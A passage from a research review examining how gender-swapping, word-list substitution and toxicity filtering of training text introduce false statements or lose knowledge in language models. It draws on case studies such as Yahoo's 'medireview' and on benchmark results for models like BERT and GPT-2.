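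These rates are unlikely to hold for ordinary text, because the researchers picked source passages with many names and demographic words for their length, and some passages ran to 20 sentences. The two studies also counted errors differently, so their figures don't show that careful human rewriting produces ten times as many errors as a crude program. Gupta and colleagues judged single sentences and found mostly mismatched pronouns, whereas the experts also counted internally consistent passages like the one about King Victor.

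### Better rewriting hides the errors

People also leave visible contradictions. In a passage evidently about Charles Darwin, one PANDA worker wrote "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". Trained models can make even more obvious errors. *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (2021) describes a neural translation model meant to switch genders in Spanish. The model changed "disponibilidad" (availability), which has nothing to do with a person's gender, into "emperbilidad", which is not a word.

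A spelling checker, a grammar model or a hurried reader can easily find mistakes like these, and a developer can then delete the sentence or restore the original. All three checks would miss "King Victor". As rewriting improves, the total number of errors may well fall, but a larger share of them may go unnoticed.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested how small models cope with misleading passages by replacing the correct answer in each passage with another name of the same type. The aim was to make the falsehoods undetectable. The researchers graded 200 swaps by hand and gave the top grade, "fluent", only if nothing in the passage hinted at the original answer. They graded a swap "borderline" if, for example, the surname "Shula" remained after the full name had been replaced. A developer who rewrites training text and judges the output by its fluency will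 accidentally favour the same kind of falsehood.

Other audits check whether an edited text keeps its label, the correct answer to the task it was collected for. An expert checked 125 texts rewritten by the perturber and found that the original labels were still right for 116. In one task, the label records whether a second sentence follows from a first. One original pair is about the Swansea striker Lee Trundle and his image-rights deal. The perturber wrote "Lisa Trundle" in both sentences, so the second still follows from the first and the label is correct, even though the real Trundle is a man.

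*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding which features of a text a classifier relies on, includes a similar audit. A reviewer found that 94 of 100 edited texts had kept their labels. The edits were not gender swaps, and the remaining errors were subtle shifts in what one sentence implied about another. High scores on such tests don't rule out false statements about real people. Görge and colleagues' test of 100 sentences was more relevant, but their judge rated only the decision to swap or not.

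### Where the false sentences come from

The errors in these studies have several sources, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

The most obvious source of errors is text about real, named people. A dictionary swap calls Garcia "she", a list of name pairs can produce a "Carl Curie", and fluent rewriting turns Queen Victoria into King Victor. Qian and colleagues suggest teaching models to leave known people unchanged, perhaps with the help of entity linking, which matches names in a text to entries in a database. This would protect Queen Victoria and probably Janet Yellen, whom the perturber renamed "John Yellen" in a headline about her confirmation as head of the US Federal Reserve. It would help less with people too obscure to be in the database. It would also face the objection that Hall Maudslay and colleagues raised against exempting named people, since sentences about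 famous executives would keep their stereotypes.

Gender swapping can introduce biological errors even in sentences that don't name anyone. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, give the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause", which they credit to an earlier survey, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019). They call such sentences unrealistic or nonsensical, which is too strong because some transgender men do go through menopause. To include transgender people, Qian and colleagues kept passages in which a rewrite had changed someone's gender but not the references to their body. They believe such passages are rare in PANDA. As with giving birth, the error comes from making such sentences too common relative to the cases they describe.

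Swapping terms can also falsify statements about groups. Changing "women" to "men" in "American women won the vote nationwide in 1920" makes the sentence false, and entity linking would not prevent the swap because the sentence names no person. The dictionary of Gupta and colleagues pairs "feminism" with "masculism", so an account of the feminist movement would become an account of a different one. In PANDA, "white supremacy" became "cherokee supremacy". Qian and colleagues removed 43 examples that either contained a newly invented slur or cast a historically oppressed group as the oppressor. They did this to avoid harm to minorities, so inoffensive falsehoods remained.

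Words for groups can have other meanings. Qian and colleagues point out that rule-based programs may turn a white shirt into "an Asian shirt", or rewrite a sentence about chess so that a black pawn attacks a black bishop. Crowdworkers also often marked nationalities such as "Australian" as racial terms, but replacing "Australian" with "Black" wrongly implies that nobody is both Black and Australian.

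Gupta and colleagues swapped racial terms in a separate experiment. Their lists include "white" and "black", the surname "Washington", and the first names "Cleveland" and "Israel". A program that applied these lists literally could change "officials in Washington" to "officials in Huang" and "the White House" to "the Black House". The check of 500 sentences covered only the gender swaps, so it does not measure how often the racial swaps caused such errors.

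### Rules for a valid swap

Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) set stricter rules in *Counter-GAP* because they were testing whether models can work out who a pronoun refers to equally well for men and women, and a nonsensical passage would spoil the comparison. They rejected a swapped passage if it contradicted common knowledge, for instance by giving a historical person the opposite gender, or if the swap changed or obscured who the pronoun referred to.

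To meet these rules, the researchers drew on 1,575 books of fiction, which seldom mention real people. They extracted 2,585 passages, each with two male and two female names, and made three altered versions of each by swapping the names within the passage and, in two of the versions, the genders as well. Three people read every version. If their majority answers differed across the four versions, the researchers discarded the whole set. They also removed sets that mentioned real people and dropped some others at random to balance the genders, which left 1,002 sets. Because some sets were dropped at random, the fall from 2,585 to 1,002 is not an error rate.

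The rules suit a test set better than a training set. Reading 10,340 passages three times each takes about 31,000 judgements, and checking billions of words this way would be impractical. Choosing fiction also avoids factual errors mainly because fiction states few facts about the real world. That choice doesn't help with encyclopedias and news reports, from which a model learns much of what it knows about real people.

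### A defence of counterfactual text

Qian and colleagues do not regard every false statement as a defect. They argue that researchers are not strictly obliged to reproduce the world exactly as it is, and could write about a past in which the first person on the moon was nonbinary. They present their work as evidence that rewriting can make models fairer, but they do not recommend it for every purpose. For example, they say it may not suit data for detecting misinformation, where names and genders should stay as they are. They also weakened all associations alike, because deciding which ones are harmful is often subjective.

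This defence is reasonable for an experiment that tests whether weakening associations with gender reduces bias, because a few invented kings do not invalidate the result. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that people will ask about history. Readers of an alternative history usually know that it is fiction, but a rewritten encyclopedia passage looks just like a true one. The procedure that produced FairBERTa's training text added no marker to distinguish them, so a model would learn from both in the same way.

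### What reading cannot show

A model trained on a false sentence will not necessarily reproduce the error. If it trains on one passage about King Victor and a great many about Queen Victoria, it will probably still name the right monarch. Much less has been written about Lee Trundle, so a few rewrites could make up a large share of what a model learns about him. Readers are likely to miss errors about obscure people, so an audit may find mostly errors about famous people, which are likely to do the least damage.

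Reading sentence by sentence can also miss damage that shows up only across the whole collection. An auditor would be right to accept "The nurse said he was tired" each time it appears, and would have to count the nurses to find that half of them are now men.

Finding out whether these errors affect the model takes a training experiment, because reading the text can't show it. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped occupations, then trained models of two sizes on the result. Both models became less dependent on stereotypes, with a smaller gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. Testing whether such a model has also learned falsehoods about the people in the documents would require asking it questions about them.

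## Automatic replacement and removal of offensive words

Gender swapping usually leaves some true sentences in a collection, but word-list substitution changes every occurrence of a listed word. If the change makes one kind of sentence false, no true version of it remains in the collection. Filters that do this predate today's language models, and two of them failed publicly.

### Filters that altered published text

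By March 2001, Yahoo's free e-mail service was changing words in the formatted messages it delivered, for security rather than to remove offensive language. According to Pinsent Masons' *Yahoo admits changing users' e-mail content*, a spokeswoman told Reuters that the words were commands in JavaScript, a programming language that attackers can use to write malicious programs. *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* (2002) lists seven replacements, including "review" for "eval", "espresso" for "mocha" and "statement" for "expression".

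The program matched strings of letters even inside longer words, so replacing "eval" with "review" turned "medieval" into "medireview" and "evaluate" into "reviewuate". Yahoo did not tell the senders, and people pasted the altered text into web pages. The newsletter NTK found 1,150 instances of "medireview" on more than 640 sites, in texts that included university papers, bibliographies and newspaper columns. Farber (2002) forwarded NTK's report to a mailing list as *Yahoo's editing word corruption*. A reprinted New York Times book review contained the phrase "medireview chronology", and some readers wondered whether the word had a subtler meaning than "medieval". Yahoo had admitted using the filter by 18 July 2002, when *Yahoo E-mail Filter Under Scrutiny* (Naraine, 2002) reported on it.

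A language model trained on those pages would probably have learned "medireview" as a rare synonym of "medieval", which does little harm. Replacements that produced real words were worse because they could make a sentence false without making it look odd. For example, replacing "mocha" with "espresso" turns "Mocha contains chocolate" into "Espresso contains chocolate". NTK could count uses of "medireview" because practically every search result for it was an error. Most search results for "espresso" are genuine uses, so nobody knows how far those errors spread.

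The other filter belonged to OneNewsNow, the news site of the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group. The site republished Associated Press stories and lacked the staff to check them all. Its news director said that "gay" put homosexuality in a positive light, so the filter changed the word to "homosexual". The Los Angeles Times' *Gay becomes Homosexual* (2008) reports that when the sprinter Tyson Gay won his semifinal at the US Olympic trials, the site called him "Tyson Homosexual" under the headline "Homosexual eases into 100 final at Olympic trials".

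This time the program replaced a whole word, but the word was a surname. Bartl and Leavy's exemption for proper names would have prevented the error if their software had recognised the name, which is harder when a headline gives only the surname. The altered headline is also grammatical and reads as a claim about the sprinter's sexuality.

Language Log's *U.S. sprinter undergoes search-and-replace* (2008) shows that altered headlines reached Google News. OneNewsNow corrected the sprinter story, but at the start of July its archive still called the basketball player Rudy Gay "Rudy Homosexual". The site later removed "gay" from its filter. Many bloggers repeated the error, but as a joke, so their readers knew who the sprinter was. "Medireview" spread uncorrected because the people who copied it had not noticed it.

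Not every story of this kind is true. In one, a newspaper changed "back in the black" to "back in the African American"; Language Log traces this story to a practical joke at the Fresno Bee in 1990. Reuters did publish a report in which "Queen Elizabeth" lays up to 2,000 eggs a day, evidently because someone had expanded "queen" in an article about bees.

### Using a word and mentioning it

A program that matched whole words and skipped names would still damage sentences about words. Philosophers distinguish between using a word to talk about the world and mentioning it to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. Quoting someone else is also a form of mention.

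When a sentence uses a word, a close synonym usually leaves its claim about the world intact. "The crippled sailor reached the shore" and "The disabled sailor reached the shore" describe the same event. When a sentence mentions a word, a replacement changes what the sentence is about. Suppose a dictionary contains this entry:

> "Crippled" is an outdated word for "disabled".

If a developer's program replaces "crippled" with "disabled" everywhere, the entry becomes:

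> "Disabled" is an outdated word for "disabled".

The original entry defines "crippled" as roughly "disabled" and describes it as outdated. The altered entry no longer contains "crippled", so the definition is lost and "disabled" is described as outdated instead. A model trained on the altered entry gets evidence that "disabled" is outdated, which could lead it to advise people against using the word the developer preferred.

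Automatic replacement corrupts the entry even if it is reworded. "Write 'disabled', not 'crippled'" becomes "Write 'disabled', not 'disabled'", and "Many people find 'crippled' offensive" becomes a false statement about "disabled". Chang and colleagues found that models learn from paraphrases as well as from exact copies, so such sentences could together teach a model the wrong definition. The much larger number of sentences that use "disabled" in the ordinary way would count against that definition, since they are evidence that the word is current. The damage should therefore be greatest for words that people discuss more often than they use.

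Automatic replacement can falsify quotations, which report a person's exact words. Suppose a court record states that a foreman called an injured worker "crippled" and that the judge treated this as an insult. If a program replaces the word with "disabled", the foreman appears to have called the worker "disabled", and the ruling no longer makes sense. Replacement also corrupts statements about how language has changed. "Charities once wrote 'crippled' where we write 'disabled'" becomes "Charities once wrote 'disabled' where we write 'disabled'". Unless the program exempted proper names, it would also give the Hospital for the Ruptured and Crippled, which opened in New York in 1863, a name it never had.

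Gligorić and colleagues add journalism, research, teaching and personal testimony to the kinds of writing that have to repeat harmful language. They focus mainly on counterspeech, replies that oppose hateful or false claims. One of their examples rejects the claim that a COVID vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy". A rule that replaced this phrase with "a vaccine" would turn the reply into a denial that the COVID vaccine is a vaccine.

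Skipping anything in quotation marks would protect some of these sentences, but people often omit the marks in informal writing, as Gligorić and colleagues point out. They also tested whether language models could distinguish use from mention. GPT-4, the best of the three they tried, misclassified 20 percent of the replies opposing hate speech as hate speech and 23 percent of the replies opposing misinformation as misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better, but matching words against a list cannot distinguish use from mention.

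### Blocklists and the text they removed

Developers of web text collections have more often deleted text containing offensive words than replaced the words. The best-documented case is C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google researchers used to train the model T5. One of its filters removed every document that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which included "sex", was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

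Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list reduced the collection from 395 to 365 million documents and from 198 to 156 billion words and punctuation marks, a loss of about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 words, and the remaining ones about 430. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, and a single mention was enough to remove a whole medical or legal text.

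The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations, including discussions of same-sex marriage, were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of removed documents, the researchers judged 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore text the list was meant to catch, but the losses were still substantial.

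Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Their dialect software was trained on tweets, so its labels for longer web pages are rough, though the differences are large. They advised against using blocklists to filter web collections. Other developers were already turning to trained classifiers, which score a whole document instead of looking for single words.

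### What toxicity filters cost

Filtering with classifiers also has drawbacks. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on collections from which they had removed documents above various toxicity scores. Perspective, a Google tool, produced the scores by estimating how likely readers are to find a text insulting, obscene or threatening. The researchers started with a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, and also tested the list itself.

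| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Detection of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (scores above 0.9 removed) | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Medium (above 0.5 removed) | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Heavy (above 0.3 removed) | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

The percentages are changes from a model trained on the unfiltered text. Filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. The word list harmed detection as much as the medium filter did, but reduced toxic output less. Removing the least toxic documents instead improved detection by 1.4 percent.

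Scores on most kinds of question answering fell as well. The average loss was 0.7 percent with the light filter, 2.0 percent with the medium and 2.7 percent with the heavy. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that scores may have fallen simply because the models had less text to learn from. But when they removed 27 percent of the text for low quality, the average score rose by 1.2 percent, so the kind of text removed also matters. Toxic documents also scored higher for writing quality than other documents, partly because books contain a good deal of both toxic and well-written text. A control that removed the same amount of text at random would be needed to separate the two explanations.

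These scores measure reading comprehension as well as factual knowledge, because many of the tests include a passage that contains the answer.

### Mixing C4 with text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided shrinking the training data by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained small versions of OLMo on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up from 0 to 25 percent of the mixture, in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice. Adding the posts raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion words and word pieces.

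Li and colleagues expected the toxic text to help because of how models represent concepts. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. In an experiment with a tiny model and artificial sequences, they measured a pattern's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other. Overlap was high for patterns that were rare in the training data and fell as they became more common. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may therefore overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity would disturb those concepts too.

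To test this, they used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it writes. They first trained simple classifiers to find the parts of the model that best separate toxic from harmless text, then steered 30 of those parts away from toxicity. The results below cover two sets of prompts. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text.

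| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model before steering but less toxic after the same steering. Weak steering barely raised its prediction error, but strong steering raised it more than it raised the C4 model's. Its advantage in toxicity was greatest at 10 percent 4chan text and shrank as that share grew. The advantage also appeared with a common method that trains a model to favor some answers over others. After that training, the model with 10 percent 4chan text scored 27.5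 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the model trained on C4 alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained less than two points.

The toxic text hardly changed the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2 percent with no 4chan text and 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan text. The average over eight other tests stayed at 51 or 52 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU, so a model this small had little room to show a large loss of facts. But there is no sign in these results that leaving out toxic text harmed the model's knowledge of other subjects.

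The C4 model lacked knowledge of toxicity itself. Most 4chan posts use abusive language rather than discuss it, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would gain from the dictionaries, court records and histories that a blocklist removes. A model might learn to recognise abuse from those texts without seeing so many examples to imitate.

### Replacement compared with deletion

Replacing the word "crippled" in its own entry can leave a wrong statement that contradicts any true ones in the training text, while deleting the entry leaves a gap. Some researchers use this effect to make a model forget a subject, by replacing the subject's distinctive terms. But deletion can make a collection more one-sided, for example when a blocklist removes replies that quote a false claim but misses politely worded versions of the claim.

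A visible gap is also easier to repair. The NTK report that Farber forwarded suggested that Yahoo should have replaced the vowels with asterisks, because people would have noticed sooner. Similarly, replacing "crippled" with a neutral marker in training text would leave the entry incomplete but not false.

Two studies have compared deletion directly with replacement, though neither used a fixed word list. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small pretraining collection in which 3.39 percent of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Having a model rewrite those sentences slightly improved the trained model's general performance but reduced its bias surprisingly little. Deleting them reduced bias much more but slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences also lowered performance, which suggests that the loss of text caused the drop. A general performance score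 would not show whether rewriting had also introduced a few false statements.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studies fine-tuning on harmful examples, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Replacing half of these examples with corrected answers reduced the rate of this misbehaviour to 14.1 percent, compared with 26.3 percent after deleting the same examples. The model with corrected answers also scored 26 points higher on medical questions. Replacement can be better than deletion when the new text is right, but substituting words from a list includes no check that it is. No published experiment appears to have tested matching models, one trained after substitution and the other after deletion, on what the listed words mean or who said them.

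## Tests of models trained on gender-swapped text

Most tests of models trained on gender-swapped text date from 2022 to 2024. They used BERT, GPT-2 and similar models, which are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The retrained models did much worse than the originals on sentences where gender matters, but about as well on general tests of facts and language. Differences in what the tests measured explain much of this apparent conflict.

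### Scoring gender knowledge and neutrality together

Most tests of gender bias give a model a high score for treating men and women alike, so a model that has lost the meaning of "queen" can still do well. Zakizadeh and colleagues designed the DiFair test to detect this loss. It has 2,506 sentences, each with one gendered word missing. In 1,522 sentences nothing reveals the gender, as in one about someone who became an advisory editor of a mathematics journal in 1958. The other 984 contain a clue, such as the word "lady" in "The lady made ___ Spurs debut in the North London derby".

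About three quarters of the sentences in DiFair came from Wikipedia and the rest from Reddit. Two annotators independently sorted 3,293 candidates, and the researchers discarded the 13.4 percent on which the annotators disagreed, along with some unsuitable ones. They also replaced names and dates with random ones so that models could not answer from memory. DiFair can therefore test whether a model treats "Penelope" as a woman's name, but it can show little about what the model knows of any real person.

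For each sentence, let m be the probability of the most likely male word and f that of the most likely female word. The three scores are:

gender-specific score = average of |m − f| over the sentences with a cue

gender-neutral score = 1 − average of |m − f| over the sentences without a cue

combined score = 2 × specific × neutral / (specific + neutral)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it stays close to the lower one. A model that always gave both genders the same probability would have a perfect neutral score and a combined score of zero. A human annotator who did the same task had a combined score of 93.85 out of 100.

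Zakizadeh and colleagues continued training BERT-base and a later variant, RoBERTa-base, on a tenth of Wikipedia plus gender-swapped copies. For BERT-large and ALBERT-large, they used existing CDA versions from Google researchers. They also tested models given extra training with more dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. This extra training used no swapped text, so these models serve as a rough control for the effect of extra training.

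| Model | Extra training | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Combined | First guess is a gendered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 | 80.0% |
| | CDA | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 | 71.1% |
| | Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 | 74.9% |
| BERT-large | None | 64.83 | 58.70 | 61.61 | 82.4% |
| | CDA | 44.34 | 84.26 | 58.11 | 76.4% |
| | Dropout | 19.70 | 91.09 | 32.40 | 75.2% |
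| RoBERTa-base | None | 57.99 | 73.38 | 64.78 | 80.5% |
| | CDA | 32.77 | 82.58 | 46.92 | 76.1% |
| | Dropout | 57.27 | 78.90 | 66.37 | 77.4% |
| ALBERT-large | None | 43.19 | 90.71 | 58.51 | 73.6% |
| | CDA | 26.38 | 93.04 | 41.10 | 72.1% |
| | Dropout | 50.98 | 71.43 | 59.50 | 75.5% |

CDA made all four models more neutral in sentences without a gender cue, but also less decisive in sentences with one. BERT-base's gender-specific score fell by 24 points after CDA but only 3 points after dropout training, so extra training alone probably explains little of the loss. The comparison doesn't support the same conclusion for BERT-large, because dropout lowered its score more than CDA did. Zakizadeh and colleagues suggest that this model may store gender in a few pathways that dropout happened to prune.

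Whether CDA made BERT-base worse overall depends on how one combines the two scores. The harmonic mean fell from 60.82 to 48.85, but the ordinary average hardly changed, from 60.97 to 60.25. Before CDA, the average gap between the male and female words was 1.6 times as large with a cue as without one, and afterwards it was 2.5 times as large. In relative terms, the retrained model distinguished the two kinds of sentence better than the original did, although the gap was much smaller in both.

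### Less confidence or more wrong answers

A lower gender-specific score could come from a general decline in filling blanks. To check for this, Zakizadeh and colleagues again counted how often the first guess was a gendered word, right or wrong (the last column of the table). For BERT-base this rate fell by about a tenth after CDA, while the gender-specific score fell by about two fifths. The model's ten most likely words included a gendered one in 96.8 percent of the sentences, compared with 98.1 percent before. General decline can thus explain only a small part of the loss. (It explained more in the distilled models described earlier.)

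The model could also have come to prefer the wrong gender. If it had done so confidently and often, the gap between the two probabilities would have stayed large, because the score ignores which gender is favoured. The gap shrank, so the model's predictions must typically have moved towards an even split. Zakizadeh and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the lower scores to insufficient confidence. The model may still have switched to the wrong gender in some sentences, for example by going from 70 percent "she" and 10 percent "he" to 35 and 45 percent. The published scores don't show how many, but counting how often the model's first guess had the right gender would have.

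Lower confidence causes errors when a model generates text by sampling words according to their probabilities, even if the correct word is still the most likely. Suppose a model gives "she" 55 percent and "he" 21 percent in a sentence about giving birth, which is about the average gap in BERT-base after CDA. If it always chose the most likely word, it would write "she", but if it samples, it will pick "he" 28 percent of the time when it picks one of the two.

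The loss can also occur when the original weights stay unchanged. Zakizadeh and colleagues also tested adapters, small modules inserted into a model and trained while the rest stays frozen. BERT-base with adapters trained on swapped text had a gender-specific score of 34.32, almost the same as after ordinary CDA. At least in this version, the training overrode the original knowledge without erasing it, since that knowledge was still in the frozen weights and removing the adapters would bring it back.

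### Which cues survived

Swapping should preserve links between two listed words, such as "he" and "his", and shrink links between a listed and an unlisted word by the factor (1 − 2r), whether those links are facts or stereotypes. DiFair can be used to test this prediction because Zakizadeh and colleagues report the gender-specific score separately for five kinds of cue. The next table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the original gap between male and female words remained after CDA.

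| What reveals the gender | Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | ALBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another pronoun | 174 | 81% | 88% | 70% | 87% |
| A gendered noun, such as "lady" | 182 | 50% | 75% | 61% | 45% |
| A first name | 338 | 57% | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| History or other context | 220 | 50% | 59% | 54% | 49% |
| A biological fact | 70 | 57% | 51% | 55% | 58% |
| Nothing (neutral sentences) | 1,522 | 38% | 38% | 65% | 75% |

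Pronoun cues were preserved best in every model, as expected from the arithmetic. For biological cues, such as giving birth or having a beard, the gap shrank by 42 to 49 percent. The gap would disappear in evenly swapped text, but BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had already learned from large amounts of unswapped text, which may explain why some of it remained.

The gap should shrink by the same factor for facts as for stereotypes. On average over the four models, 55 percent of the gap remained in the biological sentences and 54 percent in the neutral ones. But the individual models differed. Both BERT models lost more of the neutral gap than of the biological one, while the other two lost more of the biological gap. With 70 biological sentences and four models, the averages may match partly by chance.

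The gendered nouns did worse than predicted. "Lady" and "gentleman" are on practically every swap list, so the gap for these nouns should have survived about as well as the gap for pronouns, but in two models it shrank by half or more. The original gap probably had two sources. One of the test sentences describes a man whom the fans criticised before he became captain of his club. BERT would lean towards "his" there because of the word "man", but also because texts about club captains are mostly about men. CDA weakens the second link, so the gap shrinks even if "man" means the same as before. If so, part of the fall in the gender-specific score is a loss of stereotype that the test counts as a loss of knowledge. Another possible reason is that the training list lacked some of the rarer nouns in DiFair, such as "abbess".

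Results for first names were about as bad as those for biology, which makes sense if the swap left names unchanged. The group labelled "history and context" is too mixed to interpret. It includes a sentence about the baptism of a future US president, one about fraternities and sororities, and one in which the cue is "my mom".

Zakizadeh and colleagues varied the years in the test sentences and found that most models favoured one gender more strongly when the year was earlier. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) largely removed this sensitivity in BERT-large. This further supports the arithmetic, since years are not on any swap list and swapping should therefore break their link to gender. However, most officeholders in 1850 were men, so removing the link may not be an improvement.

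### Changed answers about common knowledge

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether models kept their answers about differences between groups after debiasing. They built a test called BiaScope to compare existing debiasing methods, including CDA, with their own method of altering a model's weights. GPT-4 wrote statements of common knowledge, and five student annotators checked that each was reasonable and unbiased. The statements cover gender (for example, a mother gives birth to the child, and males generally have more muscle mass), race (such as differences in skin tone) and religion (such as Christians celebrating Easter).

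Their retention score is the percentage of statements on which the retrained model makes the same prediction as the original. After CDA, BERT kept 75 percent of its answers about gender, 79.17 percent about race and 93.75 percent about religion. GPT-2 kept 67.86 percent of its answers about gender. Chen, Li and colleagues had already published the same CDA figures under another name in *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024), so the two papers count as one experiment.

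The score measures agreement with the original model, so the original model gets 100 percent. The score would go down if BERT corrected a wrong answer after CDA, while an answer would count as retained if BERT kept the same wrong answer. The annotators checked the statements but not BERT's original answers, so the 25 percent that changed may not all be errors.

The number of statements also appears to be small. Chen and colleagues give no total, but most of BERT's retention scores are multiples of 1/48 and most of GPT-2's are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that each model was tested on a few dozen statements. If BERT was tested on 48, CDA changed its answer on 12 of them, and its retention rate for similar statements could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 85 percent.

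Dropout training again provides a control. BERT kept 87.5 percent of its gender answers after dropout training, so about half of the changes after CDA may come from extra training of any kind. GPT-2 kept 71 percent, which means it kept its answers to only about one more statement than after CDA. The BERT result is some evidence that swapping changes answers, but the GPT-2 result provides hardly any.

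CDA also seemed to do little to reduce bias in this experiment. Chen and colleagues measured bias with the StereoSet stereotype score, which is the percentage of cases in which a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped word than to an anti-stereotyped one. The ideal score is 50. With CDA, BERT's score fell from 60.28 to 59.61, and GPT-2's rose from 62.65 to 64.02.

This conflicts with DiFair less than it appears to, because the StereoSet score depends on which word is more likely, not on the size of the gap. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60 percent and "she" 20 percent after "the engineer said", and CDA changes these to 45 and 35. DiFair would record that the gap shrank from 40 to 10 points, but StereoSet would record no change because "he" is still more likely. Partial swapping could therefore remove much of a stereotype without affecting the stereotype score.

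By the same reasoning, lower confidence alone should leave the retention score unchanged. Some of BERT's answers did change, so either BERT had only slightly favored its original answers or the training did more than reduce its confidence. For example, "Females tend to live longer" is true, but a small model may have rated "males" almost as likely even before the training.

### Facts that have nothing to do with gender

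Other researchers found little harm. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained BERT and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with gender-swapped copies added. In one version they adjusted all the weights. In the others they froze the model and trained only extra parameters, such as adapters, amounting to less than 0.3 percent of the model.

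The researchers then ran LAMA, a collection of four tests that present facts as sentences with a missing word. Google-RE covers people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. T-REx covers a wider range of encyclopedic facts, ConceptNet covers common sense, and SQuAD consists of reading-comprehension questions turned into statements. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the right word was among the model's ten most likely predictions.

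| Model | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 28.7 | 56.9 | 38.8 | 44.6 |
| BERT, CDA on all weights | 21.4 | 53.7 | 37.6 | 47.2 |
| BERT, CDA with adapters | 22.0 | 51.7 | 36.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2, original | 10.9 | 31.1 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-2, CDA on all weights | 15.1 | 33.0 | 16.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-2, CDA with adapters | 14.1 | 32.6 | 19.1 | 18.2 |

Xie and Lukasiewicz report losses of 0 to 6.8 percentage points for the versions with few trained parameters, and conclude that these versions largely maintain factual knowledge. But a loss of 7 points is large on Google-RE, the one test about individual people. BERT started at 28.7 percent there, so for about a quarter of the facts it could recall, the right answer was no longer among its ten likeliest words.

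It is doubtful that swapping caused the loss. The program leaves "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" unchanged because the sentence contains no word on Xie and Lukasiewicz's list, which has no first names. Swapping could do indirect harm by changing "her" to "his" in a later sentence about Curie's childhood in Warsaw, which may make it harder for a model to connect that sentence with Marie. But the loss could equally be ordinary forgetting during further training. Xie and Lukasiewicz could have separated the two explanations by training a third model on the same Wikipedia text without swaps, but they did not.

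The lack of a control model trained on unswapped Wikipedia also makes the gains harder to interpret. The paper attributes them to the many facts in Wikipedia, which is reasonable. Google had already trained BERT on Wikipedia, whereas OpenAI had left it out of GPT-2's training text, so GPT-2 had more to learn from it. But the swaps could still have reduced how much GPT-2 learned. If unswapped Wikipedia would have raised its Google-RE score to 18 percent, for example, the swaps would have reduced the gain by 3 points. Each LAMA result also comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point mean little.

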